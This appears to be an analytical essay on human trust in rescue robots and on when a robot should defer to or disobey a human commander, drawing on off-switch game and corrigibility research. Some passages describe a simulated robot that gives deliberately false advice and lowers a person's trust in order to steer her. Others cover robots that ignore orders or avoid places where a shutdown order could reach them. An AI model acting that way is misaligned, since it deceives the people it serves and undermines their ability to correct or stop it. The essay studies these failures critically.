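Researchers usually study whether people will follow a robot's advice as a question of trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a common definition of trust as a person's attitude that the robot will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. To choose a message, the robot needs a more specific estimate, the probability that she will act on its advice. This probability is one of the terms P(r | a) in the stairwell example, and it can be surprisingly hard to predict from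 the robot's record.

### Following a robot that had just got lost

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people followed a guide robot, first in ordinary conditions and then in a mock fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of the volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

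While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, although exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just got lost. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) reports that even one mistake could cause a large loss of trust in their earlier experiments. But Georgia Tech notes that this loss of trust occurred in simulations without a realistic emergency. A robot that had learned from those simulations would have predicted that many of the 13 people who saw it fail would leave the way they came. Instead, all 13 followed it, though that is too few people to show that everyone would.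 If only 80% of people would follow, a group of 13 would still all follow about one time in 18.

The researchers also tried worse failures on a few more people. Computerworld's *people trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* reports that five people followed the robot after seeing it break down. In another version, the robot pointed towards a dark room full of furniture. Two people went towards it, and most of the group did not take the safe way out. According to the paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only errors during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot.

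The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. They also consider that the volunteers, mostly students, may have known they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The last three reasons would matter little in a real fire.

These volunteers were evacuees, not commanders. An evacuee decides for herself, in smoke, with the robot as almost her only source of advice, while a commander decides for other people and can compare the robot's report with what the crews say. Unlike the volunteers, the operators in the NIFTi tunnel took back control when their robot faltered. A robot therefore can't assume that people will ignore it after an error or obey it in an emergency.

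*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot that sent them a different way from the crowd, which helps only if the robot is right.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. They analysed data from 140 people recruited online, only three of whom had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. Each person worked with a simulated robot on three missions to search eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30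 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game, and the team had to start the search again.

One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes called a building safe when gunmen were inside. Either version could give its verdict alone, with a confidence level (such as 78%), or with what its sensors had found.

| Robot | What it added to the verdict | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
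|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | Nothing | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty camera | Sensor findings | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | Nothing | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right | Sensor findings | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation led to significantly more correct decisions and completed missions, but did not significantly change how often people followed the robot's advice. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure in the table.

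The faulty robot's people made better decisions because they became more selective. Let F be the share of advice that people followed, C the share of decisions that were correct, and E the share of advice that was wrong. Then the share of decisions in which someone followed correct advice is

(C + F − E)/2.

Wang and colleagues give E as 16.7%, which implies that people who heard only the verdict followed about 78% of the correct advice and 57% of the wrong advice. Those who also heard the robot's confidence followed about 96% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice. These estimates are rough because people who failed a mission repeated buildings, so the share of wrong advice may have differed between groups.

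An overall rate of following advice would hide this difference, so a robot should estimate how likely its commander is to follow a particular report, given the confidence stated in it. In this study the robot's stated confidence was useful because it dropped when the faulty camera disagreed with the other sensors. Stated confidence will not help anyone catch an error if it is just as high when the robot is wrong.

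Trust ratings would have been a poor substitute for observing what people did. They accounted for only about 19% of the variation in how often people followed advice (r = 0.431). People gave almost the same trust rating to the faulty robot that stated its confidence (6.15 out of 7) as to the perfect robot that stated its confidence (6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more when it explained itself because the robot was then more useful to them.

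People who heard only a confidence level also felt they understood the robot's decisions, although nothing the robot told them revealed that its camera was faulty. A commander in that position could make good decisions about each building and still not know to send a robot with a working camera.

### Estimating trust from successes and failures

A robot can't keep asking a busy commander how much she trusts it. Guo and Yang's method estimates her trust from what she has seen the robot do. It keeps two numbers, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts her trust as α/(α + β). After each task, the new estimate is

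t = (α + w_s · p)/(α + β + w_s · p + w_f · (1 − p)),

where *p* is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed. The weights w_s and w_f set how much a success or a failure counts for this person. A success adds w_s to α for the next round, and a failure adds w_f to β.

If α is 100 and β is 50, her trust is 0.67. Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure in an illustration. With those weights, one success from there would raise her trust to 0.71, while one failure would instead lower it to 0.50. After that failure, the robot would need five successes in a row to bring her trust back to 0.67. As α and β grow, each new success or failure changes her trust less. If the robot is right 90% of the time, her trust eventually settles at about 0.78.

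Guo and Yang tested the method on data from 39 people who supervised four drones in a simulated surveillance task and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The method's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of earlier methods. Guo and Yang also found three types of people, which they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

The method finds a new person's weights from the ratings she gives during training and from data from people who worked with the robot before. A commander who first meets the robot at a collapsed building will have had no such training, but she may have heard about the robot from someone else. In the experiment for *TIP* (2023), a model of how trust spreads through a team, two people worked with two drones and told each other their ratings. Each person then updated their trust in the drone the other had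 used.

The estimate also depends on the person finding out whether the robot was right. If the commander sends a crew another way because the robot reported a blocked stairwell, nobody may ever check the stairwell, so a correct report might not raise her trust. The formula also treats every failure alike, so it would have predicted less trust in the evacuation robot after its wrong turn, but the volunteers followed the robot anyway.

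### When the robot expects the opposite

If the robot estimates that a commander will follow its advice 30% of the time, it still has to predict what she will do the other 70%. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two models. In the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow the advice ignores the robot and decides for herself. In the reverse psychology model, she does the opposite of what it recommends. The paper cites research on reverse psychology between people, but presents no evidence that people respond to robots this way.

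Suppose a crew can leave by the east or west stairs, and the robot knows that only the west stairs are safe. It can truthfully recommend the west stairs or falsely recommend the east. The commander follows its advice with probability 0.3. If she decides for herself, she is right 80% of the time. These invented figures give the following chances that she sends the crew west:

| What she does when she doesn't follow the advice | After true advice | After false advice |
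|---|---|---|
| The opposite | 30% | 70% |
| Decides for herself | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |

A robot that expects the commander to do the opposite of what it advises will recommend the unsafe east stairs, because it predicts a 70% chance that she will then choose the west. If she instead decides for herself, that chance is only 56%, while an honest recommendation would have made it 86%. The wrong response model makes the robot both dishonest and less effective. Worse, whenever she does follow the advice, the crew heads for the unsafe stairs.

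False advice also makes the mistake harder to discover. After a lie, the robot expects her to choose the west stairs 70% of the time, but she does so 56% of the time. If the robot began with even odds between the wrong model and the right one, it would need to see about 70 decisions, on average, to favour the right one by 20 to 1. If it told the truth, the wrong model would predict that she goes west 30% of the time, but she would do so 86% of the time, and four or five decisions would usually be enough.

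### Fifteen sites and a robot that prefers distrust

Guo and colleagues simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites, with no human participants. They based the task on the reconnaissance missions in a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. At each site, the robot estimated the chance of a threat and advised the person whether to wear protective gear. It planned several sites ahead, using Guo and Yang's trust estimate and one of the two response models.

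With the reverse psychology model, the robot recommended the opposite of what it wanted the person to do whenever her trust was below about one half. When her trust was near one half, the robot even tried to lower it. In this model, a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys, and the robot could lower trust faster than it could raise it because each failure counted twice as much as a success. The robot did not manipulate her when it used the disuse model.

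These are the averages from 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. The mission score combines injuries and lost time, so a score closer to zero is better:

| What the robot assumes | What the person really does | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the opposite | Decides for herself | −809 | 0.22 |
| She decides for herself | Decides for herself | −711 | 0.48 |
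| She does the opposite, but the robot earns a bonus for correct advice | Decides for herself | −763 | 0.35 |
| She does the opposite | Does the opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| She decides for herself | Does the opposite | −878 | 0.48 |

When the person decided for herself, the robot scored 98 points lower with the wrong model than with the right one, and her final trust was less than half as high. With the wrong model, a robot with much less accurate sensors scored −803, slightly better than the one with accurate sensors, presumably because its attempts to mislead her failed more often.

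The robot also lost points for the reverse mistake, dropping 110 when it assumed the person would decide for herself but she did the opposite of its advice. The simulation therefore can't establish which model a designer should use for a real commander, since that depends on how distrustful people actually respond to robots.

The bonus in the third row is Guo and colleagues' remedy. They add λ(k) to the robot's reward at site *k* if its advice matches whether there is a threat, with

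λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)).

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last, so the robot has a reason to build trust early. The bonus recovered just under half of the 98 points lost. When trust started at 0.67, it removed nearly all of the loss.

The robot could still give false advice at the last site, where it had no future trust to protect and the bonus was tiny. In a rescue, that advice could be which way a crew should go to get out. The bonus rewards honesty but doesn't correct the robot's wrong model of the commander. A designer could forbid false advice outright, much as Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's own model. In the staircase example, a robot under that rule would get the 86% result even if it wrongly expected the commander to do the opposite of what it advised.

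### Knowing what she would do without advice

The disuse model needs its own prediction of what the commander would choose for herself. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the probability that she takes the recommended action as

t + (1 − t) · q,

where *t* is her trust and *q* is the probability that she would choose the same action without advice. With *t* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.8, this is the 86% in the staircase example. In their model, *q* depends on how she weighs injury against lost time. The robot learns these weights from her choices. If she follows its advice, it has to allow for the possibility that she would have done the same anyway.

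In simulated searches of the same kind, a robot whose weights differed from the person's lost her trust mainly when threats were common. Trust was also generally low when both were extremely cautious, even though their weights matched, because the robot planned for what might happen and the person judged its advice by the outcome. A commander who evacuates a wing on the robot's advice may similarly trust the robot less if the wing doesn't collapse, even if the risk justified the evacuation.

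A robot can also earn trust by choosing which tasks to do first. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared objects from a table while a person watched and could intervene. It started with plastic bottles and left the glass until last, because it predicted that people who didn't trust it yet would stop it from touching the glass. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot, people intervened 71% less often when this robot reached for the glass than when a robot that did not plan for future trust did. A rescue robot might check an easy corridor first for the same reason, unless a casualty is waiting in a harder one.

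### Supervising a search for 30 survivors

Two studies from 2025 tracked people's trust during simulated missions. For *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) recruited 51 people to supervise a group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. The supervisor chose how far apart the robots spread. A wider formation searched faster but detected survivors less reliably. Supervisors also solved subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust rose or fell.

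The researchers predicted trust from how quickly the robots had recently found survivors compared with their longer-term rate. Their model could respond differently to good and bad performance. They fitted it to each person's first session and tested it on the second, using one model for everybody, one for each of three groups, or one for each person. They called the groups ambivalent (59.2%), pessimistic (32.6%) and optimistic (8.2%). These percentages fit a total of 49 people better than 51, and with 49 the optimistic group would have four people.

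The group models had a lower maximum error than the model for everybody, and the pessimistic and optimistic ones also beat the individual models. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models fitted one session too closely. But the comparison favours small groups, because the largest error among four people tends to be smaller than the largest among everybody. Oddly, in the pessimistic group's model, finding survivors faster slightly lowers trust. Assigning a new commander to a group is still attractive because it needs less data than building a personal model, but the robot would have to identify her group before it knew her well.

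The study reports how well the models predicted trust, but not how well they predicted when supervisors would intervene. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) shows why this difference matters, although it simulated victims instead of commanders. More victims got out when the robots adapted their guidance than when the robots simply led the way, but the researchers detected no improvement in trust and no reduction in deaths.

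### After the robot refuses

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a robot that turns down a request for a good reason. In their firefighting game, 38 people searched a building with a robot and needed its help with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called because it was helping someone evacuate, out of the player's sight. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both cases it returned after 30 seconds.

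| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, and the explanation helped only later, with a significant difference between the groups by the end (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire before and after the game gives weaker support, since trust fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. The curt reply may also have annoyed people, so the study can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of a more considerate message.

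Some researchers therefore try to restore only enough trust for people and robots to keep working together, rather than all the trust that was lost. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) calls this trust satisficing. How much trust is enough depends on what people do at that level of trust, but the players in Webb and colleagues' study had to use the robot for some fires however little they trusted it.

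There is little evidence from people who do search and rescue work. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) examined how people moved and used the robots' interface for signs that their trust was changing, but only two of its 22 participants were emergency services professionals.

If a robot leaves its ordered route to investigate tapping, its commander will probably decide within the first minute whether to recall it, and she may not wait for her trust to recover. The players in Webb and colleagues' game trusted their robot least in that first minute. A robot that predicted her response from the players' trust at the end of the game would underestimate the risk of a recall, even if it had explained itself well.

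## Orders the robot predicts to be mistaken

A commander can ignore her robot's advice, and designers can build a robot that questions her orders. For example, it might question an order to lead a crew down the east stairwell if rubble blocks the way and its model of the commander predicts that she doesn't know.

The robot could obey the order or refuse it. It could also report the rubble and wait for the commander to confirm or change the order. Or it could ask why she wants the crew to go that way, which makes sense if she may know something the robot doesn't, such as that another team has dug a path.

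If the commander is mistaken because her map is out of date, a short correction from the robot is usually enough to fix the order. The robot's choice is harder when it can't tell whether she is mistaken or better informed, because from inside the building her order looks wrong either way.

### An order to leave the corridor

In an example with invented figures, a robot stands at the entrance to a damaged corridor with a casualty at the far end. Going in is worth +10 if the corridor holds and −40 if it collapses, and withdrawing is worth 0. The robot puts the chance of collapse at 0.1, so the expected value of going in is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5. The commander then orders the robot to withdraw.

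Suppose engineers outside are watching the walls for her. She orders a withdrawal 90% of the time when a collapse is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of collapse after her order is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

Going in is now worth about −6.7, so the robot should obey, even though nothing it can see has changed.

Now suppose the robot wrongly assumes that she orders a withdrawal 90% of the time in either case, perhaps because she often recalled it in training. Her order then gives it no information, so its estimate of the chance of collapse stays at 0.1. Going in still seems worth +5, and the robot goes in.

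The robot doesn't need a very accurate model of the commander to avoid this mistake. Entering a corridor stops being worthwhile once the chance of collapse exceeds 0.2. If the commander orders a withdrawal in 90% of the corridors that would collapse, the robot should obey as long as she also orders one in fewer than 40% of the corridors that would hold. It could therefore overestimate her false alarm rate by almost a factor of two and still choose correctly.

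A robot can also overestimate what the commander knows. Suppose it sees fresh cracks in another corridor and puts the chance of collapse at 40%, which makes going in worth −10. The commander orders it in. The robot assumes an engineer has checked the cracks for her, so she would give this order 95% of the time if the corridor is safe and 10% of the time if it isn't. It therefore lowers the chance of collapse to 6.6%, which makes going in seem worth +6.7, and enters. But if she has never heard of the cracks and is going by the floor plan, she would have given the same order either way. Her order then tells the robot nothing about the risk, and going in is still worth −10.

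A robot that underrates the commander's information disregards her orders, while one that overrates it carries out mistaken orders that it could have reported. Experience may not correct either error. A robot that ignores withdrawal orders will find that a third of the corridors it was told to leave collapse, rather than a tenth, but one of those collapses may bury it. A robot that obeys usually never learns whether the corridor would have held.

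### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this kind of choice in a general form. The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It has one possible action, worth U to her, and it moves first:

- It can act at once without giving her the chance to stop it, which is worth U.
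- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the robot's expectation and π(U) is the probability that she lets it act when the action is worth U. A rational human, who knows U, lets it act whenever U is at least 0. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

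In the first corridor, going straight in is worth 5. Waiting would be worth 9 if the commander knew for certain whether the ceiling would hold, so Δ = 4. With the commander who has the engineers, who sometimes errs, waiting is worth 6.8 and Δ = 1.8. If the robot believes that she orders a withdrawal 90% of the time whether or not the ceiling will hold, waiting is worth only 0.5 and Δ = −4.5. The robot then has an incentive to go in before she can stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a human to being struck by lightning, since neither is evidence that the action was bad.

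A robot that is certain how much its action is worth to the human should wait for the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. The researchers say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. They warn designers that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

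They also consider a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot act with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random choices. This human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A commander with a false belief is different, because she'll send a crew towards a blocked stairwell just as confidently if five lives depend on it. A robot that used this formula would be most inclined to trust her exactly when her mistake was most dangerous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the formula and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on just five statistics, but a designer would still have to estimate them for a particular commander.

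### When the answer may be wrong

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a robot from deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, because the robot mishears her or she isn't honest with herself, booking without asking has the higher average value.

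The robot can tolerate more radio errors in the first corridor. The radio could reverse about one order in five before waiting for the commander's decision became worse than going straight in, because a collapse does so much more harm than a bad hotel.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to a human from learning from her. A robot that defers commits itself to doing what she decides, while one that treats her order only as information can still ignore it, as the robot in the corridor did.

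One objection is that a robot should not defer if the human's signals are unreliable. Neth agrees that ignoring the signals can be reasonable if the robot started with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and he thinks specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is probably just as hard.

### Disobeying to give people what they want

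*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that isn't the best way to get it. The robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far, then chooses the action that best fits those preferences. The researchers compared this robot with one that always obeys.

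If the commander always gives the best order, the robot does best by always obeying. If she sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model can do better than an obedient one, but only by disobeying some of her orders. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

The researchers then gave the robot an incorrect model of the human's preferences, which in their simulations depended on ten features of each action. A robot that left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it needed to, but it still did better than the one that always obeyed.

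A rescue robot's model of its commander's goals might leave out the radio network. Suppose the commander tells the robot to stay in a stairwell because it is relaying signals for a crew below. If the model includes only finding casualties and avoiding damage, the robot will take her order for a mistake and leave, cutting off the crew's radio contact.

Milli and colleagues also studied robots that misjudge how erratic the human is. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over her possible preferences, may act differently as a result. A simpler robot, which picks the preferences that make her past orders most likely, acts the same whatever level of randomness it assumes. This advantage depends on her being noisily rational, meaning that her errors are random, but a commander with an outdated floor plan makes the same error every time.

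To detect features missing from the robot's model, the researchers had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether the model could explain each one separately. A good model nearly always can, so the robot stayed obedient if its model often failed. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. However, a commander might give a robot only ten orders in an entire rescue.

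The test can also miss errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot's software treats two different actions as one. Suppose a rescue robot records both "withdraw to the doorway" and "leave the building" as "withdraw". It will predict the commander's withdrawal orders perfectly during the test, then stop in the doorway when she wants it outside.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

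### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. But during a rescue, each may have information the other lacks, such as cracks the robot sees or reports the commander gets from engineers. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases like this. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone. Otherwise, the robot may do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

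In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it is old or modern. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Her computer | Value of running old code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, and this policy is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code. She then knows that a question means the code is modern.

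A commander could interpret a robot's questions in the same way. If the robot asks for confirmation only when it has seen damage, she can take "Should I go in?" as a warning. But she may be too busy to draw that inference, and Garber and colleagues also model a human who ignores what a question implies. A clearer message would be "Cracks in the ceiling. Should I go in?"

Adding a little communication can make the assistant defer less, because it and the human can then coordinate in new ways. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human. This supports reporting observations over refusing an order when the link can carry a full report and the commander has time to take it in.

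*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a robot of this kind shuts down when a watchful human would want it to. Two of them are that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human doesn't order a shutdown when none is needed. A rescue robot that can't tell which reports reached its commander doesn't meet the first of these. The commander in the first corridor doesn't meet the second, because she orders a withdrawal from 20% of safe corridors.

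### Declining an order and saying why

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe software they built that lets a robot refuse an order and give a reason. They list five questions a robot should consider before accepting an order. Does it know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do it now, given its other goals? Does its relationship with the speaker oblige it to? Would doing it violate any principle?

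In a demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot near the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot knows how to walk and starts to carry out the order, but its sonar detects no support ahead, so it stops and explains why. When the person repeats the order, the robot already believes there is no support ahead, so it rejects the order as unsafe before starting. The person then promises to catch the robot and tells it again to walk forward, and it does.

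When the robot gives its reason for refusing, the person learns what information would change its decision. A commander who hears "I can't enter because the ceiling is cracked" can reply that a crew has propped it up. But the robot in the demonstration accepts the person's promise without checking it. A rescue robot that did the same would enter even if the commander was thinking of a different corridor, so the robot should first check for props with its camera.

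The safety rule would also be too strict for a rescue. It treats an action as unsafe if it might harm anyone, including the robot, however unlikely the harm is. In a collapsed building, that could rule out almost every useful order. A rescue robot would need to use probabilities and values, as in the corridor example, and those depend on its model of the commander.

In Briggs and Scheutz's system, people have different levels of authority, and only an administrator can give certain orders. A rescue team could similarly let a search leader send the robot into a room but require the incident commander's approval to override a safety warning. None of the five questions directly covers an order based on a false belief, and the researchers present the system only as a proof of concept.

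Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the wording of a refusal matters too. A commander may accept "The stairwell is full of rubble" more readily than "Your order is unsafe", which can start an argument about who is in charge.

### A fixed rule or the robot's judgement

A designer could avoid these difficulties by making the robot obey every order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes something close to this, with five goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to humans comes first, then keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and finally doing the task. A robot in the first corridor would then withdraw when told to, even if it was sure the ceiling would hold.

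The best argument for such a rule is that an error in the commander model can't make the robot ignore an order. The rule still has a cost, which depends on how well informed the commander really is. These are the average values for the first corridor:

| When the commander orders a withdrawal | Robot always obeys | Robot always goes in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time before a collapse, 20% otherwise | 6.8 | 5 |
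| 20% of the time in either case | 4 | 5 |
| 90% of the time in either case | 0.5 | 5 |

Obedience gains 1.8 points with the informed commander and loses one point with a commander who orders a withdrawal at random 20% of the time. If these were the only two possibilities, the robot should obey whenever it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that the commander is informed. Obedience loses many points only with the third commander, who almost always orders a withdrawal, and such a person would probably not have sent the robot.

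Other people rely on the robot's obedience, an important advantage that the table leaves out. If the commander has told a crew that the robot is out of the corridor, they may start cutting through a wall beside the corridor. The commander is also unlikely to use a robot again after it has ignored a recall.

The case for judgement is stronger when the order sends someone into danger. If the ceiling is cracked and the commander hasn't heard about it, obeying is worth −10. Supporters of a fixed rule can reply that an obedient robot could still report the cracks first. That works if the commander has time to answer. Otherwise, the robot has to choose between the order and its own evidence.

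Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* compares robots with soldiers, who are trained to follow orders but also expected to use judgement when an order seems illegal. The comparison fits malicious orders better than mistaken ones, because the commander who sends a crew to the blocked stairwell has given a lawful order and would want to know that it was wrong.

A designer could have the robot treat two kinds of order differently. The robot would immediately obey an order to stop or withdraw and raise any objection afterwards. If an order would send people or the robot into danger that the commander may not know about, the robot would report the danger and wait. It can't undo a collapse, but it can usually go back in after a needless withdrawal, although the casualty has to wait longer.

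Carey makes a related case for hard-coding obedience to shutdown orders. In one example, a programming error gives the robot the wrong goal 10% of the time. Half of those errors lead to a loss of 50 points. These losses average 2.5 points across all cases, which is more than the maximum gain of 2. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is sure that it should continue. If the robot must shut down when told to, the human can earn an average of 0.9 points.

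Even then, the faulty robot may avoid places where it could receive the order. In a rescue, it could choose passages without a radio signal. Carey therefore recommends giving the robot a small, carefully verified shutdown module and no incentive to disable or avoid it.

More recent papers mostly keep the off-switch result but stress how much it depends on its assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about her preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that this uncertainty must be well calibrated, and that the robot must regard the human's interventions as rational enough to be evidence of what it should do.

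Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how a robot that defers because it is uncertain could learn all it can from watching people and then have no more reason to defer. A rescue robot should never reach that point, since its commander keeps receiving new reports. But a robot that wrongly believed it knew everything she knew would stop deferring to her.

These results come from proofs and simulations. They show which assumptions make deference fail, but not how often real commanders give mistaken orders, which a designer would need to know to choose between rules.

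### When the answer comes late or not at all

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to this assumption, or to the assumptions that the human is rational and the game is played only once, can stop the robot from deferring.

In the cracked corridor example, we assume that each minute of waiting loses one point. When ordered to go in, the robot isn't sure whether the commander had the cracks checked. If she did, going in is worth +6.7, and she will confirm the order. If she didn't, going in is worth −10, and she will cancel the order once she hears about the cracks.

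| Chance that she had the cracks checked | Value of going in now | Value of reporting, with an instant reply | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 minutes |
| 80% | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 5.9 | 6.4 | 30 seconds |

If the link is down, the robot should go in only if it is more than about 60% sure that the commander had the cracks checked. If a reply would take only a minute, the robot will wait for her answer when it is 80% sure but go in without asking when it is 95% sure, so an overconfident model of her is harmful even then.

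A robot also has to know whether the radio link is working before it can interpret silence. Suppose the commander in the first example can see the robot waiting at a corridor, and the robot estimates a 25% chance of collapse. If the link is working and she doesn't order a withdrawal, the robot can lower its estimate to 4%, and going in is worth +8. If the link is dead, the estimate should stay at 25%, and going in is worth −2.5, so a robot that mistakes a dead link for approval will go in when it should stay out.

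Waiting for a commander's approval can become harder when several robots work together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether robots that would each defer on their own still do so in a group. A robot that expects the others to act without approval may have more to lose by waiting. Robots that serve the same commander have little reason to race each other, but one might still follow another into a corridor because it wrongly assumes the commander approved the move.

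Before a robot goes in, the commander can tell it what to do if it loses contact, such as finish searching the room it is in and then come out. She bases that order on what she knows at the time. If the link stays down for an hour, the robot may still be following an order she would have cancelled in the first ten minutes.
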